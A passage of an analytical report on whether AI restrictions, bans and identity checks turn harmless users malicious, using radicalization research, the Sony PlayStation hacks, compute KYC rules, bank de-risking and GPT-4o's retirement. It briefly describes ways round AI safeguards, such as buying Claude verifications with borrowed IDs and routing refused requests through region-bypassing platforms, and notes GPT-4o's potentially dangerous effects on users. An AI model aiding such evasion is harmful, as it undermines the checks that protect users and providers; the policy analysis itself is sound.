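A developer whose appeal OpenAI has rejected without explanation could easily meet the first condition. They may also meet the second, since few people feel attached to a software company, and the third if the notice accuses them of abuse. The last condition fits less well, because someone who only asked for a malware-detection rule has done nothing to be ashamed of. Sherman was explaining why people who had already offended did so again, so the theory is more useful for predicting whether restrictions will make malicious users persist than whether they will turn legitimate users malicious.

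Researchers have only partly tested Sherman's defiance theory. Pesta (2021), in *School Punishment, Deterrence, and Race*, applied it to white and black American students, because excluding students from school tends to harm them in the short and long term rather than deter them. School exclusion resembles an account ban because an institution shuts somebody out. But excluded students also lose teaching and supervision, so they could get into trouble without being angry at anyone. Braithwaite (2018) goes further than Sherman and argues that defiance outweighs deterrence in most circumstances. He is writing about criminal punishment, which can take away people's freedom and jobs, so his claim probably overstates how people would react to losing a chatbot.

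### Why few people with radical opinions act on them

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe people's opinions and actions as two separate pyramids, with fewer people at each higher level. In the opinion pyramid, most people are neutral, some sympathise with a cause, fewer think it justifies violence, and fewest feel personally obliged to act. In the action pyramid, most people do nothing, some take part in legal activism, fewer break the law, and fewest commit terrorism.

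Everyone has a place on both pyramids, and a person can be near the top of one and the bottom of the other. Wolfowicz and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of people with radical beliefs ever commit radical violence. Some people act first, perhaps for excitement or because their friends are involved, and adopt the beliefs later.

The share of banned AI users who would attack anyone should be much smaller than the 1 per cent figure. That figure refers to people whose views could already lead to terrorism, whereas a customer who thinks a ban was unfair has not reached even the first level of support for violence.

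Kruglanski and the psychologist Icek Ajzen offer one reason why so few people turn to violence or sabotage. They argue that people with a goal compare the ways of reaching it, and that violence attracts mainly those who see no better option. A restricted AI user usually has several better options, including appealing the restriction, complaining publicly and using another company's model.

Studies that sample only attackers can make grievance look far more dangerous than it is. *Psychopathology of Young Terrorist Offenders, and the Interaction With Ideology and Grievances* compared 31 terrorist offenders aged 21 or younger with 75 older ones. Before their offence, 65 per cent of the younger group and 48 per cent of the older group had expressed a grievance about injustice, or 53 per cent overall (56 of 106). Only about a third had expressed anger about it, though others may have been angry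 without saying so.

To learn how risky a grievance is, we also need to know how many people have one and never attack anybody. Suppose that, in a population of a million, 200,000 people share the offenders' grievance and 100 people commit a terrorist offence. Both numbers are invented. If 53 of the 100 offenders come from the aggrieved group, the rates are:

- with the grievance: 53 ÷ 200,000 = 2.7 in 10,000
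- without the grievance: 47 ÷ 800,000 = 0.6 in 10,000

In this example, aggrieved people are about 4.5 times as likely as others to become terrorists, but fewer than 3 in 10,000 of them do. A grievance can therefore be a risk factor and still be almost useless for predicting what any one person will do.

### How closely injustice is linked to radicalization

Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled 127 studies covering 206 samples from 20 democratic countries and examined 101 possible risk and protective factors. They distinguished between radical attitudes (supporting or justifying political violence), radical intentions (being willing to take part in it) and radical behaviour (having taken part in it). The table gives the correlations for the factors closest to grievance, followed by some of the stronger factors.

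| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived injustice | .08 | .28 | .15 |
| Feeling personally deprived | .11 | .14 (not significant) | No estimate |
| Feeling that one's group is deprived | .16 | .36 | No estimate |
| Trust in institutions | –.17 | No estimate | No estimate |
| Anger | .14 | .40 | .20 (not significant) |
| Low self-control | .25 | No estimate | .28 |
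| Radical or delinquent friends | .17 | No estimate | .30 |
| Criminal record | .29 | No estimate | .35 |
| Previous imprisonment | No estimate | No estimate | .63 |

Perceived injustice is only weakly linked to behaviour. Based on the squared correlations, it accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 per cent for previous imprisonment. That comparison is rough because it relies on only three studies of injustice and two of imprisonment. Some studies of behaviour also compared known terrorists with other people, so their samples had a far higher proportion of violent people than the general population. Even so, most of the stronger factors in the table also predict ordinary crime.

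This review cannot show whether deprivation or distrust of institutions leads to violence, because too few studies measured either alongside behaviour. The correlation between distrust and radical attitudes was –.26 in studies of Islamism but only –.03 in studies that did not focus on one ideology. This makes it harder to draw strong conclusions from the lower trust in government that Chen and Yang found among Chinese students who got round the firewall.

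The correlation of .28 between injustice and intentions, which at first looks more worrying, comes mostly from studies of Islamism. These supplied ten of the 13 estimates and averaged .35, and many of their participants were thinking about how society treats Muslims. The two estimates that did not concern a particular ideology are the closest to the situation of a banned customer, who typically has a complaint but does not belong to a movement. They averaged .07, with a confidence interval from –.32 to .44, so the true correlation could plausibly be negative, zero or well above .28.

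People also seem to react more strongly on behalf of a group than on their own behalf. Intentions had a correlation of .36 with people's feeling that their group was deprived and .14 with their feeling that they personally were.

These correlations do not show that injustice causes radicalization. Of the 206 samples, 186 measured everything at one point in time, so extremist views may have made people notice more injustice. Punishment can also make people feel wronged. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* found that jihadist prisoners considered their sentencing more unjust than other prisoners did. That grievance arose after their crimes, so it can't have caused them.

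Newer research gives more support for one kind of grievance as a risk factor. In *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries. They took the 12 factors that had the highest correlations with radical intentions in the 2021 review and tested which still mattered when considered together. Three did: finding moral excuses for violence, having an obsessive passion for a cause, and believing that one's group faces discrimination.

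The result for discrimination improves on the 2021 review, whose estimate came from only 115 people and was not statistically significant. Bélanger and colleagues did not test perceived injustice, because its correlation of .28 was too low for inclusion. In most countries they surveyed supporters of the governing party, who may have less reason than others to resent the authorities. Among 80 imprisoned jihadists they also questioned in Spain, moral excuses and obsessive passion were still linked to violent intentions, but the link with discrimination was weaker and less certain. Discrimination may therefore matter more for people's stated intentions than for differences among the most committed extremists.

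### Six British measures in Northern Ireland

*The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examines the effects of crackdowns, which surveys of individuals don't show. It covers six attempts by the British government to stop attacks by Irish republicans between 1969 and 1992, and uses a statistical model to estimate how the risk of another attack changed after each one. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance summarises which attempts backfired.

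| Measure | What the government did | Risk of attacks afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls Curfew, 1970 | Sealed off a Catholic district of Belfast and searched it for weapons | No clear change |
| Internment, from 1971 | Detained nearly 2,000 suspects without trial | Rose |
| Operation Motorman, 1972 | Sent in more than 30,000 troops to retake areas that republicans controlled | Fell |
| Criminalization, from 1976 | Treated jailed republicans as ordinary criminals and gave local police responsibility for security | Rose |
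| Loughall, 1987 | Ambushed and killed eight members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) who were attacking a police station | No clear change |
| Gibraltar, 1988 | Shot dead three unarmed IRA members | Rose |

The ambush at Loughall killed more people than the shootings in Gibraltar, yet only the Gibraltar shootings were followed by more attacks, so severity alone does not explain the results. One difference is that soldiers shot three unarmed people in Gibraltar, whereas the men at Loughall were armed and in the middle of an attack, so even some republicans may have seen the Loughall deaths as a risk of war.

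Perceived unfairness is also consistent with the other two measures that backfired. Internment at first targeted only one side of the conflict, and the army detained many people who had nothing to do with the IRA. Criminalization denied prisoners the political status they previously had, which resembles Sherman's condition that a punishment condemns the person. Ten republican prisoners died in a 1981 hunger strike protesting this change. But the Falls Curfew doesn't fit the explanation well, because it angered many residents who had done nothing wrong, yet no clear increase in attacks followed.

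Operation Motorman differed from the rest because it took away territory where the IRA could organise and hide. This supports the view that denying people the means to attack can work even if it angers them. However, the operation came in mid-1972, the deadliest year of the conflict, and violence often falls after a peak anyway.

Almost any explanation of the differences is tentative, because there are only six measures and each coincided with other events. During internment, for example, British soldiers shot dead unarmed civil rights marchers on Bloody Sunday in January 1972. A count of attacks also doesn't show who carried them out. Internment could have made existing IRA members more active, or it could have provoked people who had never considered violence, and only the second effect would correspond to creating a malicious user.

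### Sony and the PlayStation 3

Sony sold the first PlayStation 3 consoles with a feature called OtherOS, which let owners install the Linux operating system and use the console as a computer. In January 2010 the hacker George Hotz announced that he had used this feature to get past some of the console's protections. Sony removed OtherOS in an update on 1 April, citing security. Owners could refuse the update, but then they could no longer play online or run some newer games.

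A loss like this should cause strong reactance, because people had paid for the feature and some were using it. The objectors who are easiest to trace acted lawfully. Several owners sued Sony for removing a feature it had advertised, and the company eventually settled.

Others tried to get Linux back. In December 2010 the hacker group fail0verflow showed that Sony had made a mistake in its digital signatures, which are meant to stop a console from running unapproved software. The mistake let outsiders work out secret keys and sign their own programs. Hotz published another important key a few days later. In January 2011 Sony sued Hotz and members of fail0verflow under American copyright and computer-fraud laws, and a court later let the company seek records of who had visited Hotz's website.

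Anonymous, a loose collective of hackers and activists, announced a campaign against Sony in early April and flooded its websites with traffic. Sony and Hotz made their settlement public on 11 April. About a week later, intruders broke into the PlayStation Network and stole personal data from around 77 million accounts. Sony shut the network down for more than three weeks. In June a smaller hacking group, LulzSec, published customer data from Sony's film studio, Sony Pictures.

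The evidence about the hackers' motives is much better for some of these events than for others, though people often tell them as a single story of revenge on Sony for removing a feature.

| Event | What is known about motive | What is only assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fail0verflow breaks the console's security | The group said it wanted to restore Linux | Nobody would have done so if Sony had kept the feature |
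| Anonymous floods Sony's websites | Its public statement condemned the lawsuits | Each participant cared about the lawsuits or the lost feature |
| Intruders rob the PlayStation Network | Sony found a file named "Anonymous" that contained part of the collective's slogan | The thieves were avenging Hotz |
| LulzSec attacks Sony Pictures | The group mocked Sony's security and said it hacked for fun | The PlayStation dispute was the main reason |

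The members of fail0verflow argued that hackers had largely left the PlayStation 3 alone while it could run Linux. That may be partly true, but Hotz had got past some of the protections before Sony's update. In August 2010, traders with an obvious financial motive also began selling a device that let people play copied games. By the definition used here, fail0verflow was evading a restriction but not malicious.

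The theft from the PlayStation Network did the most damage, and its motive is the least certain. Hotz condemned it, and Anonymous denied organising it but admitted that individual supporters might have been involved. A thief could have left the file to mislead investigators, and data on 77 million people would have been valuable to any criminal. Sony told a US congressional committee that the flood of traffic may have made the intrusion harder to notice, and that it might never know whether the people behind the flood meant to help the thieves.

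The flood of traffic is therefore the clearest case of retaliation. It came a year after Sony removed the feature but only three months after Sony sued Hotz, and the lawsuits were the main complaint in Anonymous's statement. Sherman's theory allows for this kind of reaction, in which a group defies an authority for punishing someone the group sees as one of its own.

The lawsuits probably did not turn many harmless people into attackers, though. In December 2010, supporters of Anonymous had attacked PayPal, Visa and Mastercard for cutting off payments to WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents. Those who joined both campaigns were already willing to disrupt a company, and Sony became a new target because of its lawsuits. Some people may have joined their first attack because of Sony, but there is no reliable count of them.

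### How much applies to a banned AI customer

An AI ban differs from these cases mostly in ways that suggest it is less dangerous. Northern Irish republicans lived among people who shared their grievance and had an armed organisation to join. Sony's opponents had a well-known hacker to defend and a collective that already knew how to attack websites. A banned AI customer usually has none of these. The research on intentions also suggests that a personal grievance matters less than one on behalf of a group.

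Restrictions do not create the factors most closely linked to violence, such as a criminal record or poor self-control. But companies ban accounts that look suspicious, so bans may fall on people who already have these risk factors. If some banned users retaliate, many of them will probably have been prone to such behavior before the ban, rather than provoked by it.

The figure of fewer than 1 per cent comes from research on political violence, so it could be too low for sabotage by people who share a hacking group's views and have the skills to help. A terrorist has to be ready to hurt people and to risk death or a long prison sentence, but supporters of Anonymous could join an attack from home with a free program, and many doubtless thought they wouldn't be caught. Someone who would never injure a person might still enjoy taking a company's website offline.

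An AI restriction could also become more like these cases. If a company excluded people because of their nationality, they would have the group grievance that Bélanger and colleagues linked to violent intentions. A lawsuit against a popular researcher would be even closer to the Sony case. Sony sued Hotz and sought the records of people who had visited a website, which gave many others reason to feel under attack too. OpenAI's ban on the researcher log4j could have led to a similar dispute, but the company soon reversed it and apologised, so log4j's supporters had little left to fight about.

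## Whom do identity checks and compute controls shut out?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules can exclude people because of who they are, where they live or who owns their employer, even if they have never asked an AI system for anything dangerous. Some of these rules apply to companies that rent out AI chips, known as compute providers, and mostly affect firms that want to train powerful models. Others apply to chatbot accounts and can affect any user.

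### Checks on renting computing power

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make providers check any customer about to use roughly as much computing as it took to train GPT-4. The process would have five steps:

1. The provider adds up the chip-hours each customer buys, which it already records for billing, and converts them into a total number of operations.
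2. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider collects the company's registration documents and the names, nationalities and home addresses of its owners and key staff, and verifies them.
3. The customer explains in general terms what the computing is for, and the provider watches for patterns of use that don't fit.
4. The provider reports customers who match a "high-risk" profile to the government.
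5. The provider turns away customers whom export rules exclude, and keeps a record of the decision.

A customer could match the high-risk profile because of unexplained funding, an unusually large order or strong ties to a "country of concern". A director's current post at a research institution in such a country could count as a tie. Egan and Heim wanted providers to report customers with ties like this, but to refuse only companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy certain goods.

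Hardly any individual would ever reach the threshold. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, by common estimates. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a developer who rented eight of them would need about 200 years to do that many. The scheme would therefore also miss someone who rents a single server to run an open-weight model for fraud or hacking. Egan and Heim accept that some dangerous models need little computing, and leave those to other safeguards.

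### Where the compute rules stand now

The US Commerce Department proposed a much broader scheme in January 2024. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and those customers' owners. According to National Law Review, they would also have had to report any foreigners they knew to be training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks had no computing threshold, so a foreign student renting a small server could have had to show identification. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the definition of a cloud service even included proxy services and domain name lookups.

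AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as not enacted in March 2025, and the department does not appear to have finalised it since. The rule now in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent a lot of computing to companies from China and certain other countries. A company counts as coming from one of these countries if its ultimate parent is headquartered there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

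| | Egan and Heim's proposal (2023) | Commerce proposal (2024) | Commerce rule (November 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is checked | Customers close to the threshold, and their owners | All foreign cloud customers, and their owners | Customers of overseas data centres that use advanced chips under US export controls, including who owns them |
| Threshold | About the computing used to train GPT-4 | None for identity checks | 12 million units of processing performance, supplied to companies from the listed countries |
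| What the government learns | Which customers match a high-risk profile | Which foreigners are training certain large models | Which deals need a licence |
| Who may be refused | Companies on the Entity List | Customers who can't prove their identity, and people or countries that Commerce names | Companies from countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, or from Macau, unless there is a licence |
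| Status | A proposal by researchers | Apparently never finalised | In force since 19 November |

The 2026 threshold is based on the chips' combined speed, whereas Egan and Heim's is based on the total computation performed. An H100 has about 15,800 units of processing performance, so 12 million units equals about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, those chips could do the computation needed to train GPT-4 in about two years. That is far more computing power than a hobbyist would rent, but a modest amount for an AI company.

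Some details may still change, because the department is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve the affected companies have 90 days from the start of the rule to get a licence. Congress has also considered a bill that would allow direct regulation of computing rentals. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that it was still moving through Congress at the end of July.

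Excluded companies may resent these rules, but unlike individuals, they can apply for a licence, lobby, set up a subsidiary abroad or build their own systems. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that the absence of American chatbots in China has spurred the growth of Chinese models. China would surely have built models anyway, so it is hard to know how much of that growth came from being shut out. Some Chinese models are open-weight and give blocked users elsewhere an alternative, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face's security team. Excluding a country can therefore weaken other restrictions without making anyone malicious.

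### Anthropic's identity checks

Account checks affect people who would never rent 760 chips. Anthropic says it may ask some Claude users to prove their identity when they try to use certain abilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. It accepts a passport, driving licence or national identity card as photo ID, but not a student card or temporary paper ID.

Persona, which also checks documents for OpenAI, collects and stores the images of the ID and any selfie. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view the records, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy the images to its own systems. Users whose check fails because of, say, a blurry photo can retry several times and then ask for help through an online form.

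Even after a user passes the identity check, Anthropic may ban the account if it was created in an unsupported location, if the user is under 18, or if the user breaks Anthropic's terms or usage policy. A banned user can log in and submit an appeal, which Anthropic's safeguards team reviews.

Anthropic has not published how many people it asks for identification, but it has published figures for bans of all kinds. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). Users filed about 398,000 appeals and Anthropic restored 42,000 accounts. The number of people affected could be far lower than the number of bans, because many of the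 banned accounts may have been fake or duplicates. We also can't infer how many bans were mistaken from the number of restored accounts, because most users did not appeal. Still, if even a small share of these bans hit harmless people, account enforcement has wronged many more individuals than any compute rule is likely to.

### Objections about privacy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has long opposed laws that make websites check visitors' ages, and most of its objections also apply to chatbots. Identity documents are valuable to thieves, and people can't change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. Identity checks also shut out people without a suitable document, and may stop others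 from asking about an illness, an abusive partner or a government they fear.

Anthropic replies that it collects only what it needs, encrypts the data in transit and in storage, and does not train models on it. Persona may use the data only to carry out the checks and improve its ability to prevent fraud. These limits reduce the damage from misuse of the documents but can't rule out theft from Persona. They also do little for someone who wants to stay anonymous, since Anthropic will hand over data when the law requires it.

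The conflict is milder for compute providers. Egan and Heim argue that a provider can learn enough about a project from the number and arrangement of rented chips, without looking at the customer's code or data.

Unlike filters, identity checks improve security by making it harder for users to return after a ban. A reliable check on new accounts might have kept the Tumbler Ridge shooter off ChatGPT after her ban. But it would not have identified her as dangerous when she first signed up, because an identity check doesn't reveal what a person intends.

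### Complaints from Russian passport holders

The Moscow Times describes two waves of bans on Claude users in Russia, where the service is not officially available. The first wave hit several hundred accounts in May 2026, and the second began on 1 October. One user had paid $200 a month for over a year and connected through a server in Helsinki. Users in Hong Kong, another unsupported region, reported similar bans. These users were breaking a published rule about location.

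Unlike the earlier complaints, some of those in late October came from Russians living in countries where Claude is available. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that a subscriber in New Zealand had a four-year visa and used Claude for work. Two days after taking a subscription payment, Anthropic blocked the account, immediately after the user uploaded a Russian passport. Russians in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems. Another user appealed without success and could only export old conversations.

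A user in Georgia published a letter, apparently from Anthropic's security team, about "a large number of signals" that violated the usage policy. The letter did not specify the signals. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza and Tech Times UK reported them, and is not known to have given an explanation since. Its published rules restrict access by location and do not mention citizenship.

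Nationality is an obvious suspect because the bans came straight after the passport uploads, but there are other possibilities:

- **Residence.** Meduza reports that the bans hit people outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere. Anthropic may have treated a Russian passport as evidence that the holder lived in Russia.
- **Employment.** Anthropic also excludes employees of companies registered in unsupported regions, even if they work abroad, as Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains. None of the reported cases includes enough detail to rule this out.
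- **Earlier suspicion.** Anthropic checks only some users, so the people it asked for a passport may already have had suspicious-looking accounts. Russians who were never asked, or who passed, had no reason to post a complaint.

Some users with Chinese passports passed the check, even though China is also an unsupported country. This suggests that the check doesn't exclude every citizen of an unsupported country, though it may still exclude Russians specifically.

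The number of people affected is also uncertain. Life.ru's *Claude закрывает двери* (2026) quotes an estimate that up to 90 per cent of active Russian accounts may have faced some restriction, from a request for identification to a complete block. The estimate comes from an executive at MWS AI, a Russian AI company that could gain customers if Claude became unavailable, and it covers much more than bans on Russians abroad.

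The known responses to being shut out are complaints, appeals and evasion. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026), relying on the Telegram channel Baza, describes middlemen who charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles (about $50 to $60) to get an account verified. The middlemen pay citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, some of them construction workers, a small fee to use their documents. Chinese users have compiled a guide to avoiding blocks, according to BFM.ru's *Разработчику запретили пользоваться нейронкой Claude из-за того, что у него российский паспорт*.

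If Baza is right, this trade weakens security even when the buyer only wants help with programming. Anthropic ends up with an account verified in the name of someone who has never used it, and a fraudster could buy the same service. But none of these reports describes a user who tried to harm Anthropic or anyone else because of a ban.

### Exclusion for nationality and exclusion for conduct

Someone banned for what they did can dispute the facts or promise to behave differently. The researcher log4j, for example, could argue that analysing a television was harmless, and OpenAI eventually agreed. Neither approach helps someone excluded for their nationality, because the company has the facts right and nothing the person does will change them.

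A nationality rule also gives a whole group the same complaint, and the research on radicalization linked group grievances to violent intentions more strongly than personal grievances. Bans on Russians abroad could therefore cause a more serious grievance than the same number of unrelated, mistaken bans.

However, a nationality rule need not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. A Russian abroad might blame the war or the Russian government, and find a clear rule less insulting than a notice about "cyber abuse". People may also accept a restriction more readily when it is certain. The October bans had neither advantage, since no published rule mentioned citizenship, some people from another unsupported country passed, and at least one user was accused of unspecified misconduct. If nationality was the real reason, that user was excluded for something they could not change and may also have been falsely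 accused.

The US government has explicitly excluded people by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the export-control order of June 2026 required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the two models. Stratfor's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) adds that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled the models for everyone, perhaps because it could not reliably tell which customers were American.

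Know-your-customer (KYC) checks can make a restriction narrower but more divisive. If Anthropic had known every customer's nationality, it could have kept the models available to Americans. Far fewer people would have lost access, but all of them would have been foreigners who could see Americans still using the models.

Ownership rules affect people less directly. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. One reason given in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* is that such companies could use its models to develop competing AI. An engineer in Singapore might lose access to Claude because a Chinese firm bought their employer. The engineer has done nothing wrong, but can probably see that the rule is about the owner. They could also use Claude again after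 changing jobs.

### Vetted access for researchers

Companies can also use identity checks to let people in, as OpenAI does with Trusted Access for security professionals. In August 2025, OpenAI announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program alongside GPT-5, which offers a less restricted version of the model to vetted customers in fields such as biodefence. Such programmes could spare a protein designer many of the false refusals that *RefusalBench* found.

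People with a harmless purpose but no institution to vouch for it are the most likely to miss out. A university laboratory can cite its safety committee and published work, and a security firm can cite its clients. A student, an independent researcher or someone between jobs may have only a passport and their own account of why they need access. Log4j was studying a television they owned, which is hard to present as a professional need. People in unsupported regions may be unable to apply at all. A technical fault can also exclude someone who qualifies, as seems to have happened to the OpenAI user whose documents Persona accepted.

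A rejected applicant may also feel worse than someone who never applied. They have given the company their identity and explained their work, so a refusal can seem like a judgement of them personally. No known study compares the two groups.

Vetting can also approve the wrong person. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before trial, and some scientists doubt the conclusion. But someone with his job would probably qualify for special access to a biology model, while a harmless amateur would not.

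### What happened when banks dropped their customers

Banks have carried out KYC checks for decades, so their customers' experience offers some evidence of the long-term effects of exclusion. The checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. A bank risks a large fine if it overlooks a money launderer but loses only a client's fees if it drops someone harmless. Banks have therefore often closed the accounts of whole groups they consider risky without examining each customer closely, a practice known as de-risking.

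In 2013 the British bank Barclays told about 250 money transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to send money to relatives. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated in 2018 that 80 per cent of them had closed accounts over money-laundering risks in the previous few years. Some of those customers may have been criminals, so the figure doesn't show how often banks closed accounts by mistake.

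Charities working in war zones also had trouble with banks. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American non-profits that worked abroad reported problems, mostly delays and extra charges rather than closed accounts. About 42 per cent said they sometimes carried cash instead. Those charities kept the same purpose but became harder to monitor, as do blocked users who download an open-weight model.

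Other customers fought account closures through the courts and politics. Dahabshiil sued Barclays, won a temporary injunction and later settled. In 2023, the private bank Coutts closed the account of the British politician Nigel Farage, partly over his political views, and its parent company's chief executive resigned over the dispute. The government then promised customers more notice and clearer reasons. Farage had far more influence than most people who lose an account, but his case shows how quickly an exclusion can become a political cause when it appears to target people's opinions.

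There is no known evidence that losing a bank account turned harmless customers into terrorists or money launderers. Campaigners warned that cutting off money transfers to Somalia could help al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group, by making families more desperate. That effect would be very hard to test in a country with a long-running insurgency, and studies of de-risking have mostly counted closed accounts rather than followed the people who lost them. Still, many people lost access to banking, which matters far more than access to a chatbot, and the responses that researchers and journalists recorded were overwhelmingly peaceful.

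AI companies have a similar financial incentive to exclude whole groups. Reviewing a Russian emigrant's visa and employment by hand could easily cost more than the profit on a $20 monthly subscription, so it would be cheaper to reject everyone with a Russian passport. But that would give them all the same complaint against the company, instead of separate disputes over individual decisions.

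## Have AI restrictions produced malicious users, and how many would outweigh the benefit?

No known case clearly shows an AI restriction turning a harmless person into a malicious user. The closest candidates are people who reportedly sent threatening messages to OpenAI's staff because they wanted to keep GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. Provoked users would be hard to recognise, though, so the lack of clear cases doesn't show that none exist. We can still calculate how many provoked users would cancel out the misuse a restriction prevents, and compare that number with what is known about how people react.

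### What known misusers want

Most public knowledge of AI misuse comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe people they have caught and banned. The examples below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025 and 2026 reports), and Google's summary of its own findings (2026).

| Motive | Example | Reported by | Basis for the motive |
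| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Suspected affiliates of the hacking group ShinyHunters stole companies' data | Anthropic | They demanded payment |
| Money | Scammers pretended to be looking for love | OpenAI | Inferred from the type of scam |
| Espionage | A group linked to Russia stole government email and drone software | Anthropic | Inferred from targets and methods |
| State or political influence | Accounts that seemed to originate in China produced anti-American content | OpenAI | Inferred from the content |
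| Paid influence | A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites | Anthropic | Inferred from its changing political positions |
| Ideology | A lone hacker broke into systems used by European political parties and exposed people linked to one movement | Anthropic | Inferred from the targets |
| Weapons development | A group in Yemen wrote guidance software for a rocket | Anthropic | Visible in the work itself |
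| Copying a competitor's model | Private companies tried to extract Gemini's abilities | Google | Google calls this corporate espionage |
| Revenge for a restriction | No known case | | |

Earlier reports contain similar cases. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes deceptive employment schemes and covert influence campaigns with possible links to Russia and Iran. The October edition describes an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work more efficient. Anthropic (2025) reported a shop for stolen card details and a romance scam bot. All these people had reasons to do harm that had nothing to do with losing access to AI.

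Anthropic's 2026 report also describes biologists whose research could help someone make a weapon, though Anthropic does not claim they intended harm. Some of them used a platform that bypassed Anthropic's regional blocks and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. As far as anyone knows, the refusals changed these researchers' tools but not their aims, so they are displaced users.

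However, threat reports could easily miss that a user acted out of a grievance. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse", so a customer who used a chatbot for petty revenge would probably not appear. Investigators also infer most motives from what people do, so if a banned user stole a company's customer data in revenge, the theft would look like ordinary crime. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it summarised what each user did, which doesn't show whether they had lost an earlier account unfairly.

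The biggest gap in the evidence is that someone who turns malicious because of a ban may well use a competitor's model or a downloaded one, where the company that banned them can't see what they do. To find such people, companies would have to compare the names of known attackers with their own records of mistaken bans and false refusals. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

### What users did when models disappeared

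Suddenly withdrawing a popular model gives many people the same reason to be angry at once, so hostile reactions should be easier to notice. Anthropic received the export-control order on the evening of 12 June 2026 and switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) introduced the company's announcement with "Well this is nuts". According to the announcement, the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern.

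Such a sudden, unexplained loss should cause strong reactance. But Anthropic's other models kept working, and customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports. Customers also had good reason to blame the government rather than Anthropic. There are no known reports of customers attacking or threatening anyone over the withdrawal, but nobody appears to have surveyed them, so we know little about how most of them felt.

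The reaction to the retirement of GPT-4o is much better documented. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days after protests. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Safety was apparently part of the reason. Sherwood News, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI had been unable to control the model's potentially dangerous effects on users. By then, about 800,000 people still chose GPT-4o, or 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

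In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts on X from when GPT-4o was first removed. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote of being "in full grief mode". These users had lost something that mattered a great deal to them, felt betrayed and had a company to blame, so they had gone through the early steps towards becoming provoked users.

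Most of the known responses were peaceful. Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model. Users also flooded the live chat during a podcast appearance by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2026). The #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026).

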